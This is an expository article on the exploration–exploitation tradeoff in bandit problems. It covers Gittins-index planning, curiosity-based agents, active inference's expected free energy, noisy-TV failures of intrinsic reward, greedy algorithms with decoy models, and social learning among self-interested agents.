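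Perfect planning is rarely practical. An agent with four possible actions, each with two possible results, has more than a billion billion possible histories after 20 steps. Many of these histories lead to the same beliefs, but *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of distinct belief states still grows exponentially with the horizon. Exact planning is infeasible even in tiny worlds, according to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), because the set of possible beliefs is continuous or unbounded and each step of the plan requires averaging over every world the agent considers possible.

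Researchers therefore approximate the optimal plan. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, treated parts of a larger problem as bandits so that they could use Gittins indices. Guez and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly draws one possible world from its current beliefs, simulates a future in that world, and updates its estimates. They proved that with unlimited repetitions the estimates converge on the optimal plan. In a standard maze, with up to 1.5 seconds of computing per step, the program collected a reward of 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier method. On a simpler task its advantage was negligible, 387.6 compared with 386. Other researchers train neural networks to approximate such plans without explicitly searching through future beliefs.

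### When the best plan is to stop learning

A perfect planner can also permanently settle on the wrong option. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. According to the summary in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy with a finite set of prices may never learn the truth about demand.

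For example, suppose one arm always pays 0.6, and an untried arm pays 1 with probability 0.8, though the agent doesn't know this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the untried arm's index is 0.7029, so the agent tries it. The first try fails one time in five, and when it does, the index falls to 0.5001 and the agent switches to the sure arm. Weber points out that this switch is permanent, because the agent learns nothing more about the arm it left and so never gets a reason to go back.

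After the failure, the agent abandons the arm even though it still sees a 16 percent chance that the arm's average reward is above 0.6, because it expects to lose more reward by checking than it would gain. A more patient agent is less likely to make this mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index after one failure is 0.7005, so the agent keeps trying the arm. It gives up if the first two tries both fail, which happens 4 percent of the time. A bad run later on can have the same effect at either discount factor. Some risk remains as long as the agent discounts the future at all. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended the finding to a general model of learning by experiment.

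This doesn't contradict the Lai-Robbins theorem, which covers only algorithms that do well in the long run on every problem. The discounting planner isn't one of them, because it gives almost no weight to losses in the distant future. An arm's Gittins index doesn't change while the arm goes unplayed, unlike its UCB1 score, which rises.

Harrison and colleagues describe another way to get stuck, in which the agent keeps acting but learns nothing from its actions. In their example, the chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9 × price or 0.8 − 0.3 × price. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so neither a sale nor a refusal at that price is evidence for one over the other. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 and maximizes revenue from the next customer alone will charge exactly 1, so its beliefs and price never change. The best price would be 0.78 under the first formula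 and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 8 percent of its potential revenue in the first case and 6 percent in the second. McLennan showed in 1984 that, for some pairs of demand curves, even a seller with an optimal long-term plan can end up at an uninformative price.

### Whether the conflict is still there

One reply to the Bayesian position is that the conflict remains inside the planner's calculation. The planner values each arm by adding present payoff and later payoff, and a choice that raises one can lower the other. When p is 0.52, the agent has a single goal, but it still gives up 0.02 in the first round to try the unknown arm. Half the time that arm fails, and the agent finishes with 0.52 when it could have had 1.04. Whittle, who gave his own proof of the index theorem, still described bandit problems as containing "a conflict evident in all human action", between information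 and immediate payoff.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic and disagree mostly about what "tradeoff" means. A household saving for retirement may have one goal, a good life overall, and still be unable to spend the same money twice. A perfect planner doesn't face a tradeoff if the word requires two competing goals, but it faces one as much as anyone if the word requires only that learning can reduce present payoff. The second meaning seems more useful for deciding whether the conflict is part of the problem itself, since learning can reduce present payoff however the agent represents its aims.

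A single goal also has to include the right payoffs. In simulated clinical trials, Villar and colleagues found that bandit rules gave more patients the better treatment but had much less statistical power, so they were less likely to detect a real difference between treatments. A reliable answer mainly benefits future patients. If the planner's total leaves them out, even a perfect planner will gather too little information for their needs. Villar and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps ordinary randomization for the control treatment and uses the bandit rule for the experimental ones.

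A more serious difficulty is that few agents can do the calculation. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) shows, with free software, that Gittins indices are now practical to compute for common types of bandit. But the bandit theorist Tor Lattimore, whom Scully and Terenin cite, called these problems the "miraculous case". In other problems an agent usually cannot work out what its future knowledge will be worth, and if it ignores that value, it becomes greedy. It needs a substitute, such as a bonus for unfamiliar options, a little randomness, or a schedule of tests. Some researchers go further and make information rewarding in itself.

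For such an agent, exploring and exploiting may well be separate mechanisms, even if both serve one goal. A separate rule for exploring need not perform much worse than the ideal plan. Harrison and colleagues could not solve their pricing problem exactly, although it involves only two possible demand curves. But they proved that two modified versions of the shortsighted policy lose only a bounded amount in total, no matter how many customers arrive. Both policies did so well in simulations that Harrison and colleagues judged the search for an exact optimum "pointless for all practical purposes".

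## The view that information should be a goal of its own

Some researchers argue that an agent should value information for its own sake, whereas a perfect planner values it only for the later reward it makes possible. In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) argue that the classic dilemma arises only because exploration and exploitation have to serve the same objective, reward. They propose an agent with two independent goals, reward and learning for its own sake, that pursues whichever is currently worth more. Their example is a bee that either returns to the flower with the most pollen or searches other flowers out of curiosity, regardless of how much pollen the search might bring.

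### Information as a change in memory

To compare the two goals, the agent needs a value for information. Peterson and Verstynen represent memory as a list of numbers, such as the firing rates of a group of neurons, and value an observation by how far it moves them. Four axioms constrain this value:

- It varies continuously with the change in memory, and an observation that changes nothing is worth nothing.
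- It is lowest when an observation changes every part of memory equally, because such learning favours no particular belief.
- It is never negative, even if the learning later does harm.
- If the same observation keeps recurring, its value falls below a set threshold in a finite time.

Peterson and Verstynen call the threshold boredom, and the agent stops exploring something once the value of another look falls below it. This measure of value doesn't depend on truth, so learning a falsehood can be worth as much as learning a fact. They accept this because people do seek out fiction and conspiracy theories.

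They then make two conjectures: that collecting reward and collecting information are equally important for survival, and that curiosity is sufficient for all exploration wherever learning is possible. On this basis they define the value of a course of action as the sum, over all rounds, of the reward or the information value, whichever is larger in that round. From this they derive a rule: seek reward when its expected value is at least as high as that of seeking information, and otherwise seek information. An agent rarely knows those values in advance, so their working version uses only the last round:

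exploit if R ≥ E − η, and otherwise explore,

where R is the last reward, E is the last information value and η is the boredom threshold. When the agent explores, it picks the option it expects to learn most from, with no randomness. The proof of optimality covers the full rule, not this shortcut.

### The simulations

Peterson and Verstynen tested the shortcut against seven other agents on bandit problems. One chose at random, and another mostly chose the arm with the highest estimated reward. The other five combined reward with a bonus for information, novelty, varied choices or rarely tried arms.

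The tasks included one with four arms, where one arm gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent; one with ten arms, which gave a reward either 2 percent or 1 percent of the time; and one with 121 arms and a complicated pattern of rewards. In a further test, the best of the 121 arms became the worst. The curious agent matched or slightly beat its rivals, except on a deceptive task, where it had a large advantage. In that task, the best arm's reward fell during the first 20 rounds and then recovered, and the other agents did little better than chance.

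In a foraging task, agents searched a grid for 20 targets that gave off a noisy scent. The curious agent and an agent with an information bonus both learned to collect the maximum reward of 200, but the curious agent reached it sooner. Two agents that did not learn, one following the scent and one moving at random, did not improve.

These results are less surprising than they look. In most of the simulations, the agent's memory recorded how often each choice led to each reward. The agent was therefore curious about payoffs, which a reward-seeking agent also needs to learn, even though Peterson and Verstynen stress that it never explores for the sake of reward. An agent equally curious about something else, such as a bee curious about the colour of petals, might do much worse. Peterson and Verstynen also did not compare their agent with Thompson sampling or a planner using Gittins indices,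 both of which are strong methods for stable bandits.

Peterson and Verstynen tuned each agent separately for each task, and generally reported results from the best 10 of 1,000 random settings. When they compared total reward across all the settings, the curious agent was further ahead. This robustness matters for an agent that can't be tuned in advance, but the size of the lead depends on the ranges they searched. For several of the other agents, the setting that controls randomness ran from 0.001 to 1,000, which includes values that make choices almost completely random.

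### Changing the problem

Peterson and Verstynen acknowledge that their argument is a theoretical sleight of hand, because it replaces a problem that cannot be solved with a related one that can. In an earlier version of the paper, they accepted that exploring an uncertain world with a specific goal always brings some regret.

The Lai-Robbins bound therefore still holds. Each play of the worse arm loses the same expected reward, whether the agent plays it out of curiosity or to gain reward. On stable arms, the boredom threshold also ends exploration after a limited time, so the curious agent's regret eventually grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does for the agent that tests each arm 300 times and commits. Peterson and Verstynen cite Robbins to claim that rules of this type have bounded regret, but Robbins bounded only the average loss per toss, so the total can still grow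 without limit.

The rule also has to compare reward with information, and the two have no common unit. Suppose an agent considers every success rate for an arm equally likely. It plays the arm once, succeeds and receives $0.25. If it measures information as the divergence between its old and new beliefs, using natural logarithms, the information value is 0.19, which is less than the reward, so it exploits. With base-2 logarithms, which are equally legitimate, the value is 0.28, so it explores. If the payment is counted in cents, the reward becomes 25 and the agent exploits again, although only the units have changed.

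Most of the bandit simulations avoided this difficulty because rewards were either 0 or 1. As long as information value stays between the boredom threshold and 1, the agent exploits after a success and explores after a failure, regardless of the exact value.

The conjecture of equal importance is supposed to determine how much reward a given amount of information is worth, but "equally important" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units. The conjecture is also doubtful as a claim about survival. A bee about to run out of energy needs nectar more than knowledge, while a bee with full reserves may need knowledge more. In the lifetime model of Berger-Tal and colleagues, the best mix of learning and gathering changes as the subject ages.

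Taking the larger of the two values causes another problem, because one choice often yields both reward and information. Under Peterson and Verstynen's definition, a flower that yields 0.5 in reward and 0.4 in information counts for 0.5, so the agent would prefer a flower that yields 0.51 in reward and no information.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators, adds the two values together. An agent scores each possible course of action by its "expected free energy" and favours those with the lowest. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes this quantity as the negative of a sum with two terms, so the agent in effect looks for the highest value of

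expected log of the outcome's desired probability + expected information gain.

The first term represents the agent's goals, which active inference describes as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probability for more preferred outcomes. The second term is how much the outcome will change the agent's beliefs, on average, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Suppose an agent knows that arm A succeeds with probability 0.6. It has never tried arm B and considers every success rate for B equally likely. Its desired distribution gives success a probability of 0.7 and failure 0.3.

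| Arm | Goal term | Information term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3 = −0.696 | 0 | −0.696 |
| B | 0.5 ln 0.7 + 0.5 ln 0.3 = −0.780 | 0.193 | −0.587 |

The agent tries B, although A is more likely to succeed. The information term shrinks as the agent learns about B. After two successes and two failures, the term is 0.076, B's total is −0.704, and the agent returns to A. The theory has no separate rule for switching between exploring and exploiting, which is a large part of its appeal. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* describes it as a principled solution to the dilemma.

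However, the result depends on how strongly the agent prefers success. If the desired probability of success is 0.9 instead of 0.7, A scores −0.984 and B −1.011, so the agent never tries B. The switch happens at a desired probability of about 0.87.

Neither preference depends on how many rounds are left. With the weaker preference, an agent making its last choice still plays B, giving up a 0.1 chance of success to learn something it can never use. With the stronger one, an agent that scores a single choice at a time keeps playing A even if thousands of rounds remain. A reward-maximizing planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would try B, because an untried arm has a Gittins index of 0.7029. In some versions of active inference, the agent plans through its future beliefs, which can correct the second error but not the first.

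Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, show what happens when either term is missing. An agent without preferences only gathers information, like a scientist choosing the most informative experiment, while an agent without the information gain term maximizes expected utility. They compared these two agents with one that had both terms in a simulated T-maze, where one arm holds a reward and a cue elsewhere shows which. The agent with both terms sought information and then used it to reach its goal, while the utility maximizer only exploited.

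*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) reports results for a similar maze, with three steps per trial and a reward in the correct arm 98 percent of the time. Over 200 trials, the active inference agent always went to the cue first and earned 1.92 on average. A planner that gives no value to future information reached the correct arm in 82 percent of trials and earned 1.22.

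That planner is a weak comparison because it assumes that its uncertainty will resolve on its own. The reward-maximizing planner described in the previous section would also visit the cue. If a loss cancels a reward, visiting the cue and then spending two steps in the correct arm earns 2 × 0.96 = 1.92 on average. Entering an arm at random earns an average of zero in the first step and about 1.84 over the next two. The T-maze therefore shows the advantage of anticipating what one will learn, which does not require information to be a goal of its own.

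### Where the information term comes from

Defenders of active inference claim that curiosity follows from Friston's free energy principle, under which organisms act and perceive to minimize variational free energy, a measure of how poorly their model of the world accounts for what they observe. They argue that an organism that always does this must also choose actions that will minimize free energy in the future, and that it should use expected free energy to choose them.

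Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the last step. They applied the formula for variational free energy to a future time and averaged over the observations the agent might make. To get expected free energy, one has to subtract the information gain from the result, so they conclude that the exploratory term is "present by construction".

In the two-armed example, their version removes B's 0.193, so the agent stays with A. Millidge and colleagues make the stronger claim that their version discourages exploration, because it penalizes information gain. In this example another term exactly offsets that penalty, so the agent is indifferent to information. On either reading, minimizing free energy in the future gives the agent no reason to explore.

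They propose a different objective, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective keeps the same information term and has a clearer rationale. They also leave open the possibility that expected free energy could be derived in continuous time, where the free energy principle began, and they do not object to using it in practice.

Later work has only partly repaired the derivation. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recovered expected free energy, together with a penalty for changing beliefs, by minimizing a variational free energy. To do so, they first added "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which make informative plans more probable from the start. Planning and perception then use the same procedure, but information gathering still seems to be assumed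 rather than derived, because Nuijten and colleagues describe these priors as necessary for it.

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compared four ways of writing expected free energy and found that the published justification supports only two of them, neither of which is the sum of goal value and information gain. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) starts from physics and treats expected free energy as a fairly universal objective for selecting a system's "paths of least action". Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, proposed that one can also read such information terms as the cost of processing information.

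The origin of the curiosity term matters for the claim that exploration is innate to decision making. If the term followed from a principle that every organism must obey, every organism would be curious. If theorists add it by choosing a suitable objective or prior, active inference describes curious agents without showing that agents have to be curious.

### Intrinsic reward and the noisy television

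Machine-learning researchers usually build curiosity into an agent as an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself and adds to the reward for its task. This is most useful when task rewards are rare. A robot that receives a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 for everything else gets no guidance until it first finds the exit, but a reward for seeing something new can lead it to explore unfamiliar rooms.

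Early methods rewarded surprise, according to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026). The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its intrinsic reward is the size of its error. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, so the agent moves on.

The method fails when something remains unpredictable however long the agent watches. In the standard example, an agent exploring a maze finds a television showing random images. Every image is a surprise, so the agent keeps watching and neglects the rest of the maze. The problem also arises when the agent controls the source of the noise. *CIG* (2026) describes a test maze in which one action gives the walls new random colours, so the agent can produce endless novelty without moving.

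*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty. Prediction error includes both, but more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself.

A common remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. Suppose an agent's error in a corridor starts at 1 and halves on every visit, while its squared error in predicting a fair coin stays at 0.25. By the fourth visit, the error in the corridor is 0.125, so an agent rewarded for error will prefer the coin from then on. An agent rewarded for progress receives 0.125 for that fourth visit, because its error fell from 0.25 to 0.125, and nothing for watching the coin.

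*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* now includes the improvement of a predictor in its definition of computational curiosity. Under this definition, a curious agent has a predictor that can learn, updates it while acting, receives a reward when the predictor improves, and uses that reward to guide its choices.

Another remedy is to train several predictors and reward the agent for going where they disagree. Predictors that have seen enough tosses will all give the coin a 50 percent chance of heads, so the reward disappears even though none of them can predict the next toss. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists this method alongside others based on information gain and learning progress. It also describes methods that reward an agent for reaching unusual states, whether or not it can predict them. These methods make the agent explore widely, but random images can still attract it,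 since each image may count as a new state. Active inference agents have some built-in protection because they prefer observations that are "both informative and predictable" (*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, 2019).

These remedies help the agent ignore what it cannot learn, but it may still spend time learning things it has no use for. If the television showed a very long film on repeat, an agent rewarded for progress might watch until it knew every scene. A perfect planner would stop watching at once if the film had no bearing on its reward. To make a curious agent do the same, a designer has to connect the information to the task again, for example by limiting what the agent tries to predict, and information is then no longer entirely a goal of its own.

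### The exchange rate between two goals

Under each of these accounts, the designer still has to decide how much reward a given amount of information is worth. A designer who adds an intrinsic reward multiplies it by a weight. Peterson and Verstynen searched weights from 0.001 to 10 for the competing agents that combined reward with a weighted bonus. In their own agent, the choice of units and the boredom threshold determine how information is valued against reward, and they say they cannot yet derive the best threshold for a given environment.

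In active inference, how much the agent values information relative to reward depends on the strength of its preferences and on an implicit weight of 1 on the information term. Kouw makes that weight explicit. With a weight of 1, the agent minimizes expected free energy, and with a weight of 0, it has no drive to gather information. In the two-armed example with the weaker preference, the agent tries B only if the weight is above about 0.44.

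Kouw's agent calculates the weight using a formula that its designer chose, so nobody has to tune the weight itself. The agent requires the expected information gain to be at least as large as the entropy of the desired distribution, which measures how spread out the agent's preferences are. In the example, that entropy is 0.61, more than the information gain either arm can provide. The weight therefore rises to its cap, which Kouw set at 1,000, and the agent chooses based on information alone.

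So these accounts move the tradeoff into the weighting of two goals, which may make it harder to resolve. A planner that maximizes only reward can in principle use its beliefs and its horizon to calculate how much present reward to give up for information. That calculation can't set the weighting when information is also a goal of its own, because neither goal is then a means to the other.

Curiosity can still be a good substitute for exact planning when that is impractical, as Peterson and Verstynen's deceptive task suggests. And if an organism values knowledge for its own sake, playing B earns it less reward but isn't a mistake by its own standards. Peterson and Verstynen accept that it is an empirical question whether curiosity can explain all exploration.

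## When an agent can succeed without exploring

Unlike the perfect planner and the curious agent, a greedy agent never deliberately chooses an option for what it will learn from it, and one unlucky result can leave it stuck on a worse option. Yet some greedy agents do well, often because they know something about how their options are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when such knowledge is enough for a greedy agent to succeed.

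Whether an agent can succeed without exploring matters in practice because exploration disadvantages today's patient or customer, while most of the benefit goes to later ones. It also makes software more complicated, and an online shop cannot force its users to try new products.

The greedy agent has a list of models that each give an average payoff for every arm, and the true model is on the list. The agent starts with some data, such as one trial of each arm. In every later round, it finds the model that best fits all its data so far and plays the arm with the highest average payoff in that model.

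### Self-identifiability and decoys

A problem is self-identifiable if learning the true average payoff of any worse arm would reveal that the arm is worse. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.4, and the agent knows only that the two probabilities sum to 1. If it learns that B's average payoff is 0.4, it can infer that A's is 0.6 without playing A again.

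A greedy agent does well here even after a bad start. Suppose it tries each arm once, and A fails while B succeeds. The agent then plays B, but because the arms' success probabilities sum to 1, each failure of B is as much evidence for A as a success of A would be. B fails 60 percent of the time, so it takes about 10 plays of B, on average, to cancel out the bad start. Whichever arm the agent plays, it gets evidence for A with probability 0.6, so its choices don't affect how fast it learns. Its expected total regret is about 2.5, however long the game lasts.

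Now suppose the agent knows of no connection between the arms. The same bad start, which has probability 0.16, leaves it stuck on B, with a model in which A pays 0 and B pays 0.4. This model is a decoy, a false model whose best arm is actually a worse arm but pays exactly what the model predicts. The agent plays B because of the model, and B's results match the model, so the agent never sees a reason to try A. The expected loss is at least 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 a round, or about 320 over 10,000 rounds.

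A problem is self-identifiable exactly when the agent's list contains no decoy. Only some kinds of knowledge rule out decoys, as the example with the same two arms shows.

| What the agent knows in advance | What A could pay if B pays 0.4 | Is there a decoy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anything from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| The two payoffs differ by 0.2 | 0.2 or 0.6 | Yes |
| The two payoffs sum to 1 | 0.6 | No |
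| The better arm pays 0.6 | 0.6 | No |

An agent that knows the size of the difference knows how much reward it would lose by choosing the worse option, but it can't learn from B's results whether B is the worse one.

### How a greedy agent stays on a decoy

Slivkins and colleagues proved that the same division holds for any finite list of models. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy agent's regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each arm, it has a positive probability of playing the decoy's best arm in every later round, so its expected regret grows linearly.

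The proof of failure combines two chance events. In the initial trials, every arm except the decoy's best one gives results close to what the decoy predicts. After that, the average result of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true value in every round. If both happen, the decoy always fits the data best. The events are independent because they involve different arms, and each has a positive probability, so the probability that both happen is also positive.

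The proof that the agent succeeds uses the fact that, on a finite list of models, any model that is wrong about an arm's payoff is wrong by at least some fixed amount. Once the agent has played a worse arm often enough, the arm's average result is accurate enough to rule out every model that is wrong about it. In a self-identifiable problem, all the remaining models rate that arm as worse than some other, so the agent stops playing it.

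The theorem shows that permanent failure is possible, but its probability may be tiny. For two arms, and models whose payoffs differ in steps of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum probability is e^(−200c) for some positive constant c. Even if c were 1, that would be less than one in 10^86. The actual probability may be much higher, since it was at least 16 percent in the example with unrelated arms.

This probability determines whether the failure matters in practice. If it were one in a million, with a loss of 0.2 a round, the expected loss from getting stuck would take about 240 million rounds to reach the loss that the Lai-Robbins formula gives for the same two arms. More initial data can make failure less likely.

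Greedy algorithms succeed in self-identifiable problems largely because these problems are easy. Slivkins and colleagues showed that regret in them grows more slowly than the number of rounds for any algorithm that never plays an arm once its data have established, with high confidence, the arm's expected reward and that another arm is better. An agent can meet this mild condition whether it explores a great deal or not at all.

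### Why most structured problems have decoys

One might expect greed to work whenever results on one option carry information about the others. This turns out to be too optimistic. In a linear bandit, each arm has several features and its average payoff is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. Suppose a website chooses between two headlines and two pictures, each coded as +1 or −1, and its profit per visitor is

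w₁ × headline + w₂ × picture.

If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.2, the best page is (+1, +1), which earns 0.8, while (+1, −1) earns 0.4. A false model with weights 0.3 and −0.1 is a decoy because it also predicts 0.4 for (+1, −1) and predicts no higher earnings for any other page. If the website repeatedly shows (+1, −1), it learns only that w₁ − w₂ = 0.4, which is not enough to determine both weights.

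Slivkins and colleagues found that almost all linear bandits have a decoy when the weights come from a fine grid of possible values. With two features, their proof covers every case except those where the weights are nearly equal in size, which makes the second-best page earn almost nothing.

They found the same for Lipschitz bandits, where the agent knows only that similar arms have similar payoffs. For example, a doctor choosing a dose may know that a small change in dose cannot change the benefit much. If a dose does some good but less than the best one, there is a possible benefit curve that peaks at that dose and falls on both sides as steeply as the doctor's knowledge allows. The doctor could keep prescribing that dose without seeing any evidence against this curve.

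Decoys are also common when payoffs follow a quadratic or other polynomial curve, but some of them do little harm. In the proof for quadratic curves, the decoy's peak is one step to the side of the true peak and slightly lower. With a step of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, an agent misled by this decoy loses only 0.01 a round. Many businesses would accept that loss, but it is a failure by the theorem's definition because regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

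### How varied cases replace exploration

Greedy agents do better in many contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information about each case before choosing, as a doctor knows a patient's age before prescribing. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a setting in which each arm has its own unknown weights for the features of the case.

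Suppose a doctor always prescribes whichever of two drugs looks better for the patient. The benefit of each drug is an unknown coefficient times the patient's age, measured from −1 for the youngest to +1 for the oldest, with 0 as the average. The drug with the higher estimated coefficient looks better for patients older than average, and the other looks better for younger ones. If ages are spread evenly, each drug goes to about half the patients, even if the doctor's estimates rank the coefficients in the wrong order. The doctor therefore keeps getting results for both drugs and the estimates improve, because differences between patients provide the data that would otherwise require exploration.

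Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. It holds if, however one divides the possible cases in two with a straight cut through the average case, the cases on each side still vary in every direction by at least a fixed amount. When there are two arms, the greedy agent's current estimates divide the cases this way, so each arm keeps receiving varied cases. Bastani and colleagues proved that regret then grows only logarithmically, the best possible rate for this kind of problem.

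This condition is demanding. It fails if the drugs have a baseline effect that is the same for everyone, because one drug can then look better for all patients and the other may never be prescribed again. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, point out that the condition also implies that each arm is better than the other in a constant share of cases, but this isn't true of many real choices.

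Raghavan and colleagues avoided this requirement by studying a setting where all options share one set of weights, so a result on any option provides some information about the rest. In this setting, the same option can be the best every time. They assumed that each option's features vary slightly at random from round to round, and they had the agent update its estimates only after each batch of rounds.

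The proof shows that the greedy agent's data are rich enough to simulate any other algorithm. Suppose another algorithm would have tried an option whose features lie halfway between those of two options the greedy agent has tried. The average of the two observed results has the right expected value, and adding the right amount of random noise makes it statistically the same as a real trial of the missing option. With enough varied data, such combinations can simulate a trial of any option.

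The greedy agent therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after fewer rounds. If the greedy agent needs 100 rounds to gather the information the other algorithm gathers in one, and the other algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the greedy agent's regret is at most about ten times as large. The disadvantage increases as the random variation shrinks.

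Raghavan and colleagues also proved that for some problems, even with this kind of variation, every algorithm has regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Slivkins and colleagues use "easy" to mean only that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Variety also has to be of the right kind. Slivkins and colleagues showed that decoys can exist in linear problems if one option has a feature that no other option shares. For example, if only one drug contains a certain ingredient, an agent can't learn that ingredient's effect from the other drugs' results, however varied the patients are. In Lipschitz problems, decoys remain common even with varied cases, because an agent can learn little about one case from very different ones.

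### An agent that explores only when it has to

Because a decision-maker may not know whether the cases are varied enough, Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm called Greedy-First. It acts greedily for a set number of rounds, then checks after every round whether each arm's data are still growing and varied enough for its estimates to converge. If any arm fails the check, Greedy-First switches permanently to an exploring algorithm.

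Suppose a doctor sets up this check for the two drugs, expecting ages to be spread evenly around the average, but all the patients are older than average. The doctor gives each drug to 50 patients at random and then prescribes greedily. One drug now looks better for everyone, so the other gets no more patients. With a single feature, the amount of useful data on a drug is the sum of the squared ages of the patients who took it, which stays at about 17 for the neglected drug. The required minimum is the number of patients so far divided by 24, so it passes 17 after about 400 patients, and the algorithm starts to explore.

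Greedy-First's regret grows logarithmically whether or not covariate diversity holds. But the check that decides when it starts exploring cannot distinguish a drug that is worse for everyone from a good drug that had unlucky early results. If some arm is worse in every case, the algorithm always ends up switching to exploration, since any good algorithm must eventually stop collecting much data on that arm. The decision-maker can then drop the arm instead of exploring it.

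In simulations with covariate diversity, the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret, and Greedy-First matched it, never switching in 1,000 runs. When a baseline effect was added, the greedy algorithm did very badly on average. Greedy-First did best, although it switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one version of the test and 139 in another. The greedy algorithm was therefore good enough in most runs, and its high average regret came from a minority of failures.

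The evidence from real data is mixed. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of other bandit algorithms on more than 400. Bastani and colleagues also tested the greedy algorithm on four health datasets. It performed best or nearly best on three but got stuck on the fourth, which involved fetal heart monitoring.

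One troubling success came on data about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret of all but never gave any patient the high dose. Very few patients need that dose, so ignoring it led to less regret over the available data than learning who needed it. This result depends on counting every wrong dose as equally bad. If mistakes with patients who need the high dose were more serious, the greedy algorithm would do poorly.

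### Groups of people who each exploit

A group can face the tradeoff even when its members have little reason to explore. On a review site, each customer sees what earlier customers chose and how it turned out, then picks whatever looks best. Together they behave like one greedy agent and can abandon a good product after a few bad reviews.

But people often make several choices, which gives them some reason to explore for their own benefit. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) asked whether this produces enough exploration for the group. In their model, people arrive one after another, see all earlier results, and make a fixed number of choices between two options of unknown quality. Each person plans those choices perfectly but ignores the interests of anyone who comes later.

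A simplified case uses the same numbers as the earlier two-round example. Visitors to a town eat two meals each, choosing between an old restaurant known to be good 52 percent of the time and a new one that could have any success rate. As in that example, the first visitor tries the new restaurant. If the first meal is bad, the restaurant's estimated success rate falls to 1/3. One good meal would then raise the estimate only to 1/2, still below 0.52, so a second trial could not change any later visitor's next choice, and nobody goes there again. The chance that the new restaurant is better but is abandoned in this way is about 11.5 percent.

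A single diner with a long future in the town would instead go back to the new restaurant after one bad meal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the restaurant's Gittins index after that meal is 0.7005, well above 0.52. Fifty visitors with two meals each have the same information and, together, as many meals ahead of them as that diner effectively has, but no visitor would gain enough from another try to justify it.

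Banihashem and colleagues proved that this kind of failure has a positive probability for any fixed number of choices per person, if each choice carries a small penalty and people may decline to choose. The group's expected regret, averaged over the possible qualities of the options, therefore grows in proportion to the number of people. This is true whether people care about the sum of their results, only the best one, or only the worst. The proof relies on a run of early failures so bad that even a string of successes during one person's visit could not make the option look best.

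Longer visits, in which each person makes more choices, may help a great deal. The proven lower bound on the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of choices per person, but the true probability may not fall as fast. If each person kept choosing forever, the failure could not happen, because anyone could eventually find the better option alone.

A group can also learn from members who don't care which option they pick. Suppose people care only about their best result, choices are free, and everyone must use all their turns. Someone who has already had a success gains nothing from the remaining turns and may pick at random, which gives information to everyone who follows. Differences in taste can have a similar effect. Raghavan and colleagues describe work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others in which a self-interested group learns well because every option appeals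 to some share of the people who arrive. Like the varied patients, these people produce information about all the options while each chooses what looks best to them.

### Whether any decision-making system must explore

Not every decision-making system must explore deliberately. The agent that knows the two payoffs sum to 1 doesn't need to, and neither does the doctor with suitably varied patients. Both learn about their alternatives even if they choose only for immediate reward, so they face little or no tradeoff. These cases don't show that an agent can do without information about its alternatives.

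An agent usually can't tell from its payoffs alone whether it can succeed without exploring. Its predictions come true whether it has found the best arm or is stuck on a decoy. To tell the difference, it needs some knowledge of how its options are related, or a check on what it has failed to observe, such as the one in Greedy-First.

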